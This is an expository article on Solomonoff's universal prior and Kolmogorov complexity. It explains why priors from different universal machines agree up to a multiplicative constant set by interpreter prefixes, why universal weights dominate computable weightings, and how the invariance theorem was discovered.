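# Why universal priors agree up to a multiplicative constant, and what the constant costs

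## What is a universal prior?

A universal prior gives a string of symbols a higher probability the more likely a random computer program is to print it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the early 1960s while looking for a general theory of inductive reasoning, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The definition requires a choice of computer, and different computers give different priors. But any two of these priors agree up to a fixed multiplicative factor, so writers often speak of "the" universal prior.

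### Predicting the next bit

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes's rule as data arrive. The rule does not determine the prior. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an "establishment view" among Bayesians on which rationality demands coherent probabilities and proper updating but places no constraint on the prior. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that work well in some circumstances and badly in others, so no prior is universal. Solomonoff proposed a prior intended to be universal.

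Universal priors apply to a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. A predictor sees the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one. A prior P assigns each finite string x the probability P(x) that the sequence begins with x, so the probability that a 1 comes after x is P(x1)/P(x). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference, from tomorrow's weather to the colour of the next raven, can be expressed as predicting how a sequence continues.

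A predictor can learn from data only if its prior favours some sequences over others of the same length. The uniform prior gives every string of n bits the same probability, 2^(−n), so P(x1)/P(x) is 1/2 for every x. After a thousand ones in a row, the predictor still gives even odds on the next bit. Suppose instead that it puts half its probability on the uniform prior and half on the hypothesis that every bit is 1. After ten ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.9995. But after 0101010101 it gives even odds again, because its prior gives no extra probability to the alternating pattern.

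Solomonoff's prior includes every pattern that a computer can produce. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as a change from a random history to a random code. A program is chosen at random, and a fixed machine turns it into the sequence.

### Programs and their weights

Here, a program is a string of bits on the input tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A *universal machine* can imitate any other Turing machine after reading a fixed string that identifies that machine, much as a laptop can run software for an old games console after loading an emulator.

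If a fair coin supplies the input, one flip per bit, a given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so this is its natural weight. But if every string counts as a separate program, the weights sum to infinity. The two strings of length one have weight 1/2 each, the four strings of length two have weight 1/4 each, and so on, so every length contributes a total of 1.

The remedy is a *self-delimiting* (or prefix-free) *code*, a set of strings none of which begins another, so that a machine can detect where each one ends. For example, the string 10110 has length five, which is 101 in binary, and 101 has three digits. One such code encodes the string as three ones and a zero, then 101, then the string itself: 1110 101 10110. Reading from the left, a machine counts three ones before the first zero, reads the next three bits as the length, five, then reads five more bits and stops.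 The overhead grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

For any self-delimiting code, the weights 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a string in the code, sum to at most 1. This is the *Kraft inequality*, and it can be proved with fair coin flips. The probability that the first flips spell out a given string is 2^(−ℓ). Two different strings in the code can't both be spelled out this way, because one would then begin the other, which a self-delimiting code doesn't allow. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

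The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(x) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes machine U output x. The first million digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is small because a program can generate them from a recipe for π and the number one million. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, bounds the complexity of any n-bit string by about n + 2 log n plus a constant, which is roughly the length of the string when written in the code above. Most n-bit strings have complexity close to n. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. K_U(x) depends on U, but by the *invariance theorem* a change of universal machine shifts it by at most a constant independent of x.

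The universal prior uses the same weights but counts more programs. *M_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when its input is a run of fair coin flips.* The machine here is what the literature calls a monotone machine: it reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, may print some bits before it has read everything, and can never take a printed bit back. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, write the probability as a sum:

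M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where p ranges over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if it makes the output begin with x and no shorter initial part of it does so already. Minimal programs for x never begin one another, and the Kraft inequality therefore keeps M_U(x) at or below 1. Whereas K_U(x) depends on a single shortest program that prints x and then halts, M_U(x) adds up all the programs that get as far as x, including those that go on printing afterwards.

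### A toy machine

A small machine called T illustrates the arithmetic. T reads its input until it has read one of the five programs below, then prints the corresponding output and ignores the rest of the input.

| Program | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 010101… without end |
| 100 | 1/8 | 111111… without end |
| 101 | 1/8 | 110110… without end |
| 110 | 1/8 | 11, then nothing more |
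| 111 | 1/8 | 000000… without end |

No program is a prefix of another, and the probabilities sum to 1. Only the one-bit program yields an output that starts with 01, so M_T(01) = 1/2. Only the last program yields 00, so M_T(00) = 1/8. The first value is four times the second because its program is two bits shorter.

A string can also have a high probability because several programs produce it, as with 11. Its shortest program has three bits, like the shortest program for 00, but three programs lead to 11, so M_T(11) = 3/8. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes Solomonoff's original statement of the principle, which gives high probability to strings with "short and/or numerous" descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter connect both parts of this principle with older maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and the sum includes every program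 that fits. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory, and the sum gives shorter programs more weight.

Predictions come out by division as before. After a first 0, machine T gives a 1 next the probability M_T(01)/M_T(0) = (1/2)/(5/8) = 4/5.

T is not universal, because none of its programs prints a string that starts with 10. This means M_T(10) = 0, so an observer who saw those two bits could not use M_T to predict the next one. A universal machine U has a program for every finite string x, so M_U(x) is always positive.

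### Why some probability goes missing

Suppose T has printed 11. The next bit is 0 if the program was 101 and 1 if it was 100, so M_T(110) and M_T(111) are both 1/8. Their sum is 1/4, but M_T(11) is 3/8. The remaining 1/8 comes from program 110, which prints 11 and then nothing more.

Universal machines lose probability in the same way, because a machine that can run every program must also run those that halt early or get stuck in a loop. The result is a *semimeasure*, an assignment of probabilities in which the probabilities of a string's continuations can sum to less than that of the string itself. In symbols, a semimeasure μ satisfies μ(x0) + μ(x1) ≤ μ(x) for every x and gives the empty string at most 1. An ordinary probability measure satisfies both conditions with equality. *A Technical Introduction* interprets the gap as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg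 doubts such readings, because if the sequence can end, the bits could encode that ending like anything else. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

No algorithm can, in general, discard the silent programs and rescale the rest, because none can decide for every program whether it will ever print another bit. For the same reason, no algorithm can compute M_U exactly. But an algorithm can approximate M_U(x) by running all possible inputs side by side, a few steps at a time. Whenever some input p makes the output begin with x, the algorithm adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total and skips the extensions of p from then on. The total never decreases, and it converges to M_U(x). M_U is therefore *lower semicomputable*, which means that an algorithm can approximate it from below but might not be able to determine how close the approximation is. If the total is 0.3 after a billion steps,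 the true value may be 0.3 or considerably more, depending on programs that have so far printed nothing.

For an ordinary measure, we could tell how close a lower bound on the probability of a string x is to the true value. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1, so lower bounds on the other strings give an upper bound on the probability of x, and the two bounds converge as the lower bounds improve. When an unknown amount of probability is missing, they need not converge.

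### Dominance and Levin's mixture

Semimeasures are awkward, but we use them because they can have a property that computable measures cannot. This property is defined in terms of dominance. P *dominates* Q if P(x) is at least a fixed positive constant times Q(x) for every x. A prior that dominates a hypothesis can therefore give the data a lower probability than the hypothesis does, but only by a bounded factor, however long the data. The half-and-half prior from earlier dominates both of its ingredients, with constant 1/2. The uniform prior does not dominate the hypothesis that every bit is 1, because it gives a run of n ones probability 2^(−n) where the hypothesis gives 1, and that ratio falls below any fixed positive constant as n grows.

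No computable measure dominates every computable measure, though one that did would be ideal. Sterkenburg traces the diagonal argument for this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. If such a measure P existed, an algorithm could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, the algorithm calculates, to within 0.1, the probability P gives to the next bit being 0, given the bits so far. It writes 0 if the result is 0.5 or less and 1 otherwise, so P gives each chosen bit a probability of at most 0.6. After n steps, P gives the resulting string a probability of at most 0.6^n. But because an algorithm produces the sequence, there is a computable measure Q that gives each of its initial stretches probability 1. To dominate Q, P would have to give every initial stretch at least some fixed positive probability, and 0.6^n eventually drops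 below any such bound.

The argument does not apply to M_U, because it requires calculating P's predictions to a known accuracy, which cannot be done for M_U. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970), Zvonkin and Levin showed that there is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. They gave the absence of such a measure among the computable measures as a reason for introducing the wider class.

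Levin's route to a dominating element does not have to mention random programs at all. It starts from the fact that an algorithm can list every monotone machine. Each machine, when coin flips supply its input, gives rise to a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin proved that all of them arise in this way (give or take a technicality about the empty string). So there is a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … that contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A *universal mixture* is a weighted sum of the whole list,

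ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

in which each weight is positive, the weights sum to at most 1, and an algorithm can approximate the weights from below. The last condition makes ξ lower semicomputable too, so that ξ itself appears somewhere on the list.

The mixture ξ dominates each νᵢ because every term in the sum is zero or positive. Dropping all but the i-th term therefore cannot raise the total, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every x. The constant is the weight wᵢ. If wᵢ = 1/(i(i+1)), the weights sum to 1 and the hundredth semimeasure gets 1/10,100, so ξ(x) is at least ν₁₀₀(x)/10,100 for strings of any length. M_U has the same property, because U can simulate the machine behind any νᵢ. Wood and colleagues proved that random programs and mixtures lead to exactly the same priors, except on the empty string.

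Zvonkin and Levin thought that their dominating measure captured what people intuitively mean by "a priori probability". They argued that if we know nothing about a sequence beforehand, the weakest claim we can make is that it is a random draw from this measure. They also showed that after n zeros in a row, the probability that a 1 comes next is, for most n, 1/n up to logarithmic factors. They warned against using this result to estimate the chance that the sun, which has risen about 3,650,000 times in 10,000 years, will fail to rise tomorrow. The estimate would hold only if that record were all anyone knew about the sun.

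Gács gives a more structured example, a sequence in which every other term is the next digit of π and the terms in between are independent random digits. Predictions from M converge to near certainty about the digits of π and to a probability of 0.1 for each digit at the random places, even though M is given no information about π or the arrangement. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with a partial solution to the old problem of the prior, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though the distribution is incomputable.

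### The choice of machine

Solomonoff dated his discovery to 1960 in a later lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*. His main publication on it, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), proposed four models of induction, one of which based prior probabilities on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. Solomonoff wrote in the abstract that the paper would contain few rigorous results, and that the first model was likely but not certain to be equivalent to the other three. He also listed, among the topics for informal discussion, how far the models are independent of the exact Turing machine used. Levin's framework of lower semicomputable semimeasures supplied the precision that the theory lacked.

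Changing the toy machine's table can change its predictions even when the data stay the same. If programs 0 and 111 exchange outputs, the one-bit program prints zeros forever and the three-bit program prints the alternating sequence. M_T(00) then rises from 1/8 to 1/2, and M_T(01) falls from 1/2 to 1/8. After a single 0, the probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore 1/5, down from 4/5 on the original machine.

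Whoever designs a universal machine can likewise decide which outputs get the short programs. There are infinitely many universal machines and, as Sterkenburg points out, a universal prior for each. The definition of M_U applies to every universal U and gives no reason to prefer one over another. Sterkenburg reports in his more recent survey that researchers widely regard the choice of machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory.

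## How does a fixed interpreter let one machine stand in for another?

Exchanging the outputs of two programs on the toy machine T changed its prediction after a single 0 from 4/5 to 1/5. The priors of two universal machines can differ just as much on a short string. But each machine can run the other's programs after reading a fixed string, whose length limits how much the two priors can differ.

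Let U and V be universal machines. Because U can imitate any machine, there is a string i such that

U(ip) = V(p) for every program p,

where ip is i followed directly by p. After reading i, U prints whatever V would print on reading p alone, and halts if V would halt. The string i is an *interpreter prefix*. Several strings may do the job, and the *interpreter constant* c(U,V) is the length in bits of the shortest one. The order of the letters matters: c(U,V) is the cost, on U, of imitating V.

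Wood and colleagues point out that most authors construct one particular universal machine and say little more in general than that a universal machine can emulate any other. Their definition requires a list of all monotone machines and a self-delimiting code for the positions on the list. After reading the code for k, the universal machine U does with the remaining input p whatever the k-th machine would do with p. The proof below relies on this property, and in particular on p appearing unaltered after the code for k.

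### From lengths to probabilities

The argument is simplest for Kolmogorov complexity. Take a shortest self-delimiting program p that makes V print x and halt. It has K_V(x) bits. With the shortest interpreter prefix in front, it becomes a program that makes U print x and halt, and it has K_V(x) + c(U,V) bits. U may have a shorter program of its own for x, so the result is an inequality:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V).

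The prior M_V(x) adds up the weights of all the minimal programs for x, and the same prefix works for every one of them. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ) on V. On U it has ℓ + c(U,V) bits, so its weight is

2^(−ℓ−c(U,V)) = 2^(−c(U,V)) × 2^(−ℓ).

This is how an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability. Each extra bit is one more coin flip that has to come out right, which halves the chance of getting the program. Since the factor is the same for every program, it comes out of the sum, and the translated programs have a total weight of 2^(−c(U,V)) M_V(x). Inputs that don't start with i may also lead U to x, but they can only add to the total. Therefore

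M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c(U,V)) M_V(x).

Treating the input as coin flips gives the same result without keeping track of minimal programs. The first c(U,V) flips spell out i with probability 2^(−c(U,V)). If they do, the later flips are still fair and independent, and U treats them as V would, so the output begins with x with probability M_V(x). Multiplying the two probabilities shows that M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c(U,V)) M_V(x). Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state a more general bound. For any string v, whether or not it is an interpreter, M_U(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(v)) times the probability that U's output begins with x when its input begins with v.

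Suppose, for example, that the interpreter prefix is 12 bits long and that exactly twelve minimal programs, each 5 bits long, produce x on V.

| | On V | On U, after the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each program | 5 bits | 17 bits |
| Weight of each program | 1/32 | 1/131,072 |
| Weight of all twelve | 3/8 | 3/32,768 |

So M_V(x) = 3/8, and M_U(x) is at least 3/32,768, or about 0.00009. The true value may be much higher. If U has its own three-bit program for x, M_U(x) is more than 1/8.

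Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form back into an additive one, −log₂ M_U(x) ≤ −log₂ M_V(x) + c(U,V). Young (2026) writes the bound this way in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* to interpret it as a limit on how much worse one predictor can do than another.

### The bound in both directions

V is universal too, so it can imitate U after reading a prefix of c(V,U) bits. The same steps with the letters exchanged give M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c(V,U)) M_U(x). Universal machines give every finite string a positive probability, so we can divide by M_V(x) and combine the two inequalities:

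2^(−c(U,V)) ≤ M_U(x)/M_V(x) ≤ 2^(c(V,U)).

For complexities, the corresponding statement is −c(V,U) ≤ K_U(x) − K_V(x) ≤ c(U,V). Both constants depend only on the two machines and not on x, so the same limits hold for a string of ten bits and for one of ten billion.

Suppose that c(U,V) is 12 and c(V,U) is 20. If V gives a string the probability 2^(−100), then U gives it a probability between 2^(−112) and 2^(−80). For the string in the table, however, the upper limit is 2^20 × 3/8, which is uninformative because it is far greater than 1. With these machines, the upper limit is informative only for strings to which V gives a probability below 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

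The two constants can be very different. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example with machines that print a string and halt, where a string's probability is the chance that the machine prints exactly that string. The interpreter argument is the same for these machines. Let U_nice be a simple, natural universal machine, and let s be a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, U_nice has no short program for s, so it prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0. If its input is 1 followed by y, it does whatever U_nice does with y.

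U_bad is universal because the single bit 1 is an interpreter prefix for U_nice. In the other direction, the shortest interpreter prefix for U_bad on U_nice is about a million bits long. If there were a short one, that prefix followed by 0 would be a short program for s on U_nice, and s has no short program there. So c(U_bad, U_nice) is 1 and c(U_nice, U_bad) is about a million. The string s comes close to the upper limit, since U_bad prints it with probability above 1/2.

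Any string gives a lower bound on an interpreter constant. If the shortest program for x is 500 bits long on U and 100 on V, then c(U,V) is at least 400, because a shorter prefix would give U a program for x of fewer than 500 bits.

The theorem provides a constant for each pair of machines, but no single constant works for all pairs. Using a version of complexity that does not require self-delimiting programs, Gács observes that every string has complexity zero on some optimal machine, since the machine can be designed to print that string when the program is empty. If we limit the size of the instruction table that defines each machine, only finitely many machines remain, so a single constant works for all pairs of them.

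### Why the interpreter must mark its own end

Nothing on the input tape separates the interpreter from the program. The program can be any string, so U has to recognise the end of the interpreter from the interpreter itself. Suppose the interpreter for machine A were 0 and the interpreter for machine B were 01. The input 0110 could then mean A with the program 110, or B with the program 10. After reading the first 0, U could not determine whether to start imitating A or to read on.

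Gács avoids this in his proof of the invariance theorem by putting a marker after each bit of the machine's description, 0 if more bits follow and 1 if that was the last. For example, the description 1011 becomes 10 00 10 11. This doubles the length, so a six-bit description gives a twelve-bit interpreter. For long descriptions, stating the length first, as in the self-delimiting code from the previous section, takes fewer bits. A description of 1,000 bits takes 2,000 bits with markers and 1,021 with that code.

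Self-delimiting prefixes also keep the probabilities consistent. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of the prefixes for all the machines on U's list sum to at most 1, so U in effect divides its probability among those machines. Wood and colleagues work this out exactly for machines that print nothing unless the input begins with a prefix on the list:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(I(k))) M_k(x),

where I(k) is the prefix for the k-th machine and M_k(x) is the probability that this machine's output begins with x. The interpreter bound keeps one term of the sum and discards the rest, which is why it can fall so far below the true value.

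### Why the cost does not grow with the data

U reads the interpreter once, at the start of its input, and then behaves as V. Any program for V therefore gets c(U,V) bits longer when run on U, whether it prints ten bits or ten billion.

A machine can compute everything U can and still have no fixed interpreter prefix for U. For example, a machine D might run U's programs only if every bit appears twice, so that 101 becomes 110011, and stop printing as soon as a pair fails to match. D can print anything that U can, but it has no interpreter prefix for U because the doubling applies to the whole program. A program of ℓ bits on U has 2ℓ bits on D, so its weight falls from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). If the shortest program that makes U print x has k bits, the weight of every program for x falls by at least a factor of 2^k, and M_D(x) is at most 2^(−k) M_U(x). Since k can be arbitrarily large for different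 strings, no constant factor bounds the difference for all x.

Troiani and Murfet had to design their machine so that the length of its interpreter didn't depend on the amount of data. They compare M_U with an ordinary Bayesian statistical model, which consists of a family of probability distributions and a prior over the parameter that picks one of them. The model's *evidence*, Z_n, is the average probability it gives to n observations, weighted by the prior. They wanted to show that M_U never falls below Z_n by more than a fixed factor. If they had used a different machine for each n, they would have needed a different interpreter for each n too, and no fixed length would have been enough for all of them.

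Their solution is a single machine that runs forever. It picks a region of parameter values at random according to the prior, then prints observations one at a time, narrowing the region as it goes. The region narrows fast enough that the error in the natural logarithm of the probability is at most 1/t² at the t-th observation. These errors sum to at most π²/6 however long the machine runs, so it gives the data a probability within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of Z_n. If the machine's prefix on U has ℓ bits, M_U gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) × Z_n/5.2, for every n and any observations.

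### Chains of machines

Interpreters can be strung together. Suppose that i makes U imitate V, and j makes V imitate a third machine, W. Then

U(ijp) = V(jp) = W(p) for every program p,

so ij makes U imitate W. Choosing the shortest i and j gives the chain inequality

c(U,W) ≤ c(U,V) + c(V,W).

Müller proves this as part of his Theorem 3.5. He calls c(U,V) the "emulation complexity" of V on U and treats it as the counterpart, for machines, of the complexity of a string. The other part of the theorem replaces W with a string x, which gives the additive inequality K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V) again.

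When machines imitate each other in a chain, the prefix lengths add, so the factors multiply. If U needs a 12-bit prefix to imitate V and V needs a 20-bit prefix to imitate W, then U needs at most 32 bits to imitate W. The factors are 4,096 and about a million, so M_U(x) is at least M_W(x) divided by about 4.3 billion. U may need fewer than 32 bits, because it may have a shorter prefix for W that doesn't go through V. In Müller's example, the chain from U_nice to U_bad and back takes about a million bits, although U_nice needs no prefix to imitate itself.

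A single prefix can also be split into a chain of one-bit steps. Müller notes that if machine A imitates machine B after reading 10, then after reading the 1 it already behaves like some intermediate machine, which needs only the 0 to imitate B. In the same way, a 12-bit interpreter is a chain of twelve one-bit steps.

The interpreter constant is thus similar to a distance. It is zero only if the two machines behave identically, and going through a third machine never gives a smaller total than the direct constant. Unlike a distance, c(U,V) can differ from c(V,U). Their sum, c(U,V) + c(V,U), is symmetric and equals the width, in bits, of the range that the two-sided bound allows.

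### Imitating machines that are not universal

The proof of the lower bound requires U to be universal, but it makes no use of the fact that V is. V can therefore be any monotone machine T, however limited:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c(U,T)) M_T(x).

Let T be the toy machine from the previous section, whose one-bit program prints 010101… without end, and suppose that U can imitate T after reading a 40-bit interpreter. Then M_U gives every initial stretch of that sequence, however long, a probability of at least 2^(−41). The uniform prior gives a lower probability to any stretch longer than 41 bits.

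The upper bound, by contrast, requires V to be universal. For the toy machine, M_T(10) is zero while M_U(10) is positive, so no constant multiple of M_T(10) can reach M_U(10). Being able to print every string is not enough either. Young considers a machine that copies its input to its output, and so can print any string. Its prior is uniform, which does not dominate the hypothesis that every bit is 1. M_U does dominate that hypothesis, so the copying machine's prior must fall below M_U by arbitrarily large factors.

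From machines, the bound carries over to semimeasures. Levin's theorem supplies a monotone machine T for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, except perhaps at the empty string, where M_U equals 1 and so can't be lower than ν. Hence

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c(U,T)) ν(x) for every x,

and M_U dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, as the previous section stated without going through the proof. Many machines may give rise to the same ν, and the best constant obtained in this way comes from the one that U can imitate most cheaply. (Dominance also holds for weightings of hypotheses, which take a separate argument.)

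Having an interpreter prefix for every machine is sufficient for dominance, but it isn't necessary. Young uses a construction by Wood and colleagues to describe a machine that prints at least one bit with probability 1 and whose prior dominates all the others. This machine can't have an interpreter prefix for a machine that never prints anything, because it would then read that prefix with positive probability and print nothing.

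### What imitation does not preserve

The proof counts bits of input and ignores computation time. U may need thousands of steps to imitate one step of V, so a program that finishes within a second on V might run for hours on U. Its weight is lower on U only because of the twelve or so extra bits. The two-sided bound applies to the final values M_U(x) and M_V(x). It does not apply to the running totals obtained when approximating the priors from below by running programs. After a billion steps, the total for V may include a program that the total for U will not include until much later.

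The proof also does not guarantee that U and V rank strings in the same order. With constants of 12 and 20 bits, moving from V to U can lower the probability of x by a factor of up to 2^12 and raise that of y by a factor of up to 2^20. So x is guaranteed to remain more probable than y only if V makes it more than 2^32 times as probable. The shortest program for x can also change, because the interpreter turns V's shortest program into a program for U, but U may have a shorter one that works differently.

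### Three discoveries of the theorem

Three people arrived at the invariance theorem within a decade, for different reasons. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, trace it to a report that Solomonoff published in November 1960 while working for the Zator Company. He proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest binary description has n digits. An obvious objection is that the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. Gács and Vitányi think Solomonoff handled this objection more successfully than any other in the report. Marvin Minsky gave the theorem a prominent place in a symposium report of April 1961, and Solomonoff published a proof in his two-part paper of 1964.

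How much Solomonoff proved depends on the form of the theorem. Sterkenburg describes the 1964 presentation as not fully rigorous, and Gács and Vitányi agree that the early papers are informal. They add that the definition of complexity is easy to miss, since Solomonoff used it only as an auxiliary quantity for deriving probabilities. But they credit him with proving the additive inequality, which means that the length of the shortest code is independent of the machine up to a constant. The multiplicative inequality for M_U needs a sum over programs that converges. Solomonoff's early machines used special markers to show where the input ended, which made convergence awkward to obtain, and his 1960 report got around the problem with an ad hoc correction factor. The version proved above uses the cleaner definition that Levin supplied about ten years later.

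Andrei Kolmogorov, in Moscow, wanted to measure the information in an individual object and to say what makes it random. By his own account, he reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and he published the theorem in 1965. He thought the basic discovery was that the theory of algorithms removes an arbitrary choice. It yields a complexity that is "almost invariant", because replacing one method of description with another adds only a bounded term. Solomonoff's papers seem to have received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

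Gregory Chaitin was the third to arrive at the idea. He submitted his paper to the *Journal of the ACM* in October 1966 and revised it in December 1968, and it appeared in 1969, citing both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. It studies the length of programs that compute finite binary sequences and gives a proper definition of complexity at the end. Gács and Vitányi ask whether the quantity should be named after Solomonoff, since he defined it first, but they concede that "Kolmogorov complexity" is too well established to change.

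## Why do universal weights also dominate every other computable weighting of hypotheses?

A Bayesian often starts from a numbered list of hypotheses, such as Levin's list of semimeasures or any other list that an algorithm can produce. The prior is then a weighting w that gives hypothesis i a weight w(i), and the weights sum to at most 1. One such prior uses the *universal weights* 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i on a chosen universal machine U. The Kraft inequality keeps their sum at or below 1.

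These weights dominate every computable weighting w. For every i,

2^(−K(i)) ≥ 2^(−K(w)−c) w(i),

where K(w) is the length of the shortest program that computes w, and c depends only on U. The proof turns w into a code and then treats the decoder for that code as one more machine for U to imitate.

### From a prior to a code

We cut the interval from 0 to 1 into slots, one for each hypothesis in order, with the slot for hypothesis i exactly w(i) wide. A string of ℓ bits stands for a piece of the interval 2^(−ℓ) wide. For example, 0 stands for the left half, 1 for the right half, and 10 for the left half of the right half. The decoder reads bits until their piece lies entirely inside one slot, then prints that hypothesis's number and halts. It needs no end marker, so the strings it accepts form a self-delimiting code.

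For the weighting w(i) = 1/(i(i+1)), the first i weights sum to i/(i+1), so the slots end at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Slot | Shortest code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 2/3 to 3/4 | 1011 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 3/4 to 4/5 | 11000 |

In general, hypothesis i has a code word of fewer than −log₂ w(i) + 2 bits. To see why, divide the whole interval into equal pieces whose width is the largest power of two that is at most half of w(i). Wherever the slot begins, a new piece begins within one piece's width of that point, and the slot still has room for all of it. The piece is more than a quarter as wide as the slot, which gives the bound. (If the decoder can only approximate the values of w, it may need one more bit to be sure that a piece fits.)

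Conversely, any self-delimiting code for the hypotheses defines a prior, which gives a hypothesis with a code word of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Apart from rounding, choosing a prior is the same as choosing a code, and a probable hypothesis is one with a short code word. Marcus Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, interprets the length of the true hypothesis's code word as the number of bits a predictor must learn from the data before it can do as well as someone who knew the truth.

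### The decoder as an interpreter

The decoder is a machine, D, so U can imitate it after reading an interpreter prefix of c(U,D) bits. If the code word for i follows that prefix, U prints i. Therefore

K(i) < −log₂ w(i) + 2 + c(U,D).

The prefix needs only a general routine for cutting slots and matching bits to them, which is the same for every w, and a program for w, which takes K(w) bits. Collecting the routine's length and the 2 into the constant c, and turning lengths back into weights, gives the inequality above. As with machines, the same prefix works for every hypothesis, so the added length does not grow along the list.

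No computable weighting dominates every other computable weighting. Given a computable w, an algorithm can search the list for hypotheses i₁, i₂, i₃, … such that w gives the n-th of them a weight below 4^(−n). The search always succeeds because the weights sum to at most 1. A second weighting that gives the n-th of these hypotheses the weight 2^(−n) is also computable, and it exceeds w there by a factor of more than 2^n, so w does not dominate it. The universal weights are therefore not computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists this as one of the theory's two well-known problems, since no scientist could use such a prior.

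### Weights known only from below

The universal weights, however, are lower semicomputable, because finding a shorter program for i can only raise an estimate of 2^(−K(i)). The slots above don't work for such weightings. If the estimate of w(1) rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the first slot widens and pushes all the others to the right, so the decoder would have to take back code words it had already assigned.

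The *Kraft–Chaitin construction* solves this by assigning new code words without withdrawing old ones. Whenever the largest power of two below the estimate of w(i) rises to a new value, 2^(−k), the algorithm assigns i another code word, of k + 1 bits. For example, if the estimate starts at 0.1 and climbs to 0.3, hypothesis i gets a five-bit word at the start, because 0.1 is above 1/16, then a four-bit word when the estimate passes 1/8 and a three-bit word when it passes 1/4. These take up 7/32 of the interval, or about 0.22. In general, the words for i take up less than w(i), so the words for all hypotheses together take up less than 1.

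There is always room for the next word if the algorithm cuts it from the smallest free piece that is wide enough, halving the piece as often as necessary and keeping the leftovers. The widths of the free pieces are then always different powers of two. If a request needed a width of 2^(−j) and no free piece were that wide, the free pieces would add up to less than 2^(−j). The requests, including this one, would then total more than 1, which contradicts the limit just given. The last word for i has at most −log₂ w(i) + 2 bits, so the domination inequality holds for lower semicomputable weightings too, with K(w) now the length of a program that approximates w from below.

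Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, constructs a decoder more directly. He builds a machine in stages. At each stage, if the input strings already assigned to hypothesis i have less total probability than the latest estimate of w(i), he assigns it enough unused strings to make up the difference. With coin flips as input, the finished machine prints i with probability exactly w(i). By the interpreter argument, U prints i with at least a fixed fraction of that probability, though perhaps through many long programs.

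Let w(i) be the total probability of all programs that make U print i and halt. This weighting is lower semicomputable, so 2^(−K(i)) is at least a fixed fraction of it, a result known as *Levin's coding theorem*. If many long programs for i add up to a large probability, i therefore also has a short program. The priors M_U from earlier lack this property. Sterkenburg notes that the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x does not determine M_U(x), even up to a constant factor.

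### Hypothesis 1,000 and hypothesis 2^1000

The weighting 1/(i(i+1)) gives hypothesis 1,000 a weight of 1/1,001,000, or about 20 bits. Under the universal weights, its code length is at most about 20 bits plus the length of the decoder, which is short because the formula is short. Far down the list, the difference in bits between the two weightings becomes very large.

| Hypothesis | Cost under 1/(i(i+1)) | Cost under the universal weights |
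|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 bits | at most about 20 bits plus a constant |
| a typical one near 2^1000 | about 2,000 bits | 1,000 to 1,020 bits, up to a constant |
| 2^1000 itself | about 2,000 bits | the length of a short program |

The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, but a program can print it by raising 2 to the power 1,000. If that program takes 100 bits, the universal weight of hypothesis 2^1000 is about 2^1900 times its computable weight, 1/(i(i+1)). For hypothesis 2^n, the computable weight corresponds to a code length of about 2n bits, whereas the shortest program needs little more than log₂ n bits. This gap grows without limit as n increases, so 1/(i(i+1)) does not dominate the universal weights in return.

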